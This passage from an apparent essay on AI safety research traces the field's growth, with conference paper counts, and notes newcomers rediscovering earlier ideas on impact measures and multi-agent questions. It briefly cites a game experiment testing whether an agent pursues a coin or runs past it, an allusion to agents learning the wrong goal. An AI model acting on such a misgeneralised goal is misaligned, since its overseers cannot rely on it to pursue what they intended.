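Many more people now work on these problems without any connection to the forums. By one count, which used a language model to classify titles and abstracts, the three largest machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 744 in 2025. Five of the 9 had a tie to an established safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 safety papers accepted in 2026. Most recent authors are therefore unlikely to have learned the older arguments from colleagues.

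The new names explain little of this growth. Most of it came after 2023, when language models were already widely used and their faults were obvious. But the names and the experiments that came with them made the subject easier to enter. A student can place a coin at random in a video game and see whether an agent runs past it, without having read any of the writing from 2001.

The newcomers sometimes rediscovered ideas they had missed. Karwowski and colleagues apparently did this with Garrabrant's geometric picture, and Lindner and colleagues with Arbital's idea of consulting a human about high-impact plans. In both cases the result of the missing citation was some duplicated thinking.

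This kind of recovery depends on researchers running into the same difficulty again, and some experiments can't lead them to it. Researchers studying one robot in a small room won't encounter the problem of joint impact. Those who tested agents one at a time would have had no reason to ask Dai's question about what ideas agents pass to each other. Researchers could reach that question by experiment only once they were testing agents in large groups, more than twenty years after Dai asked it.
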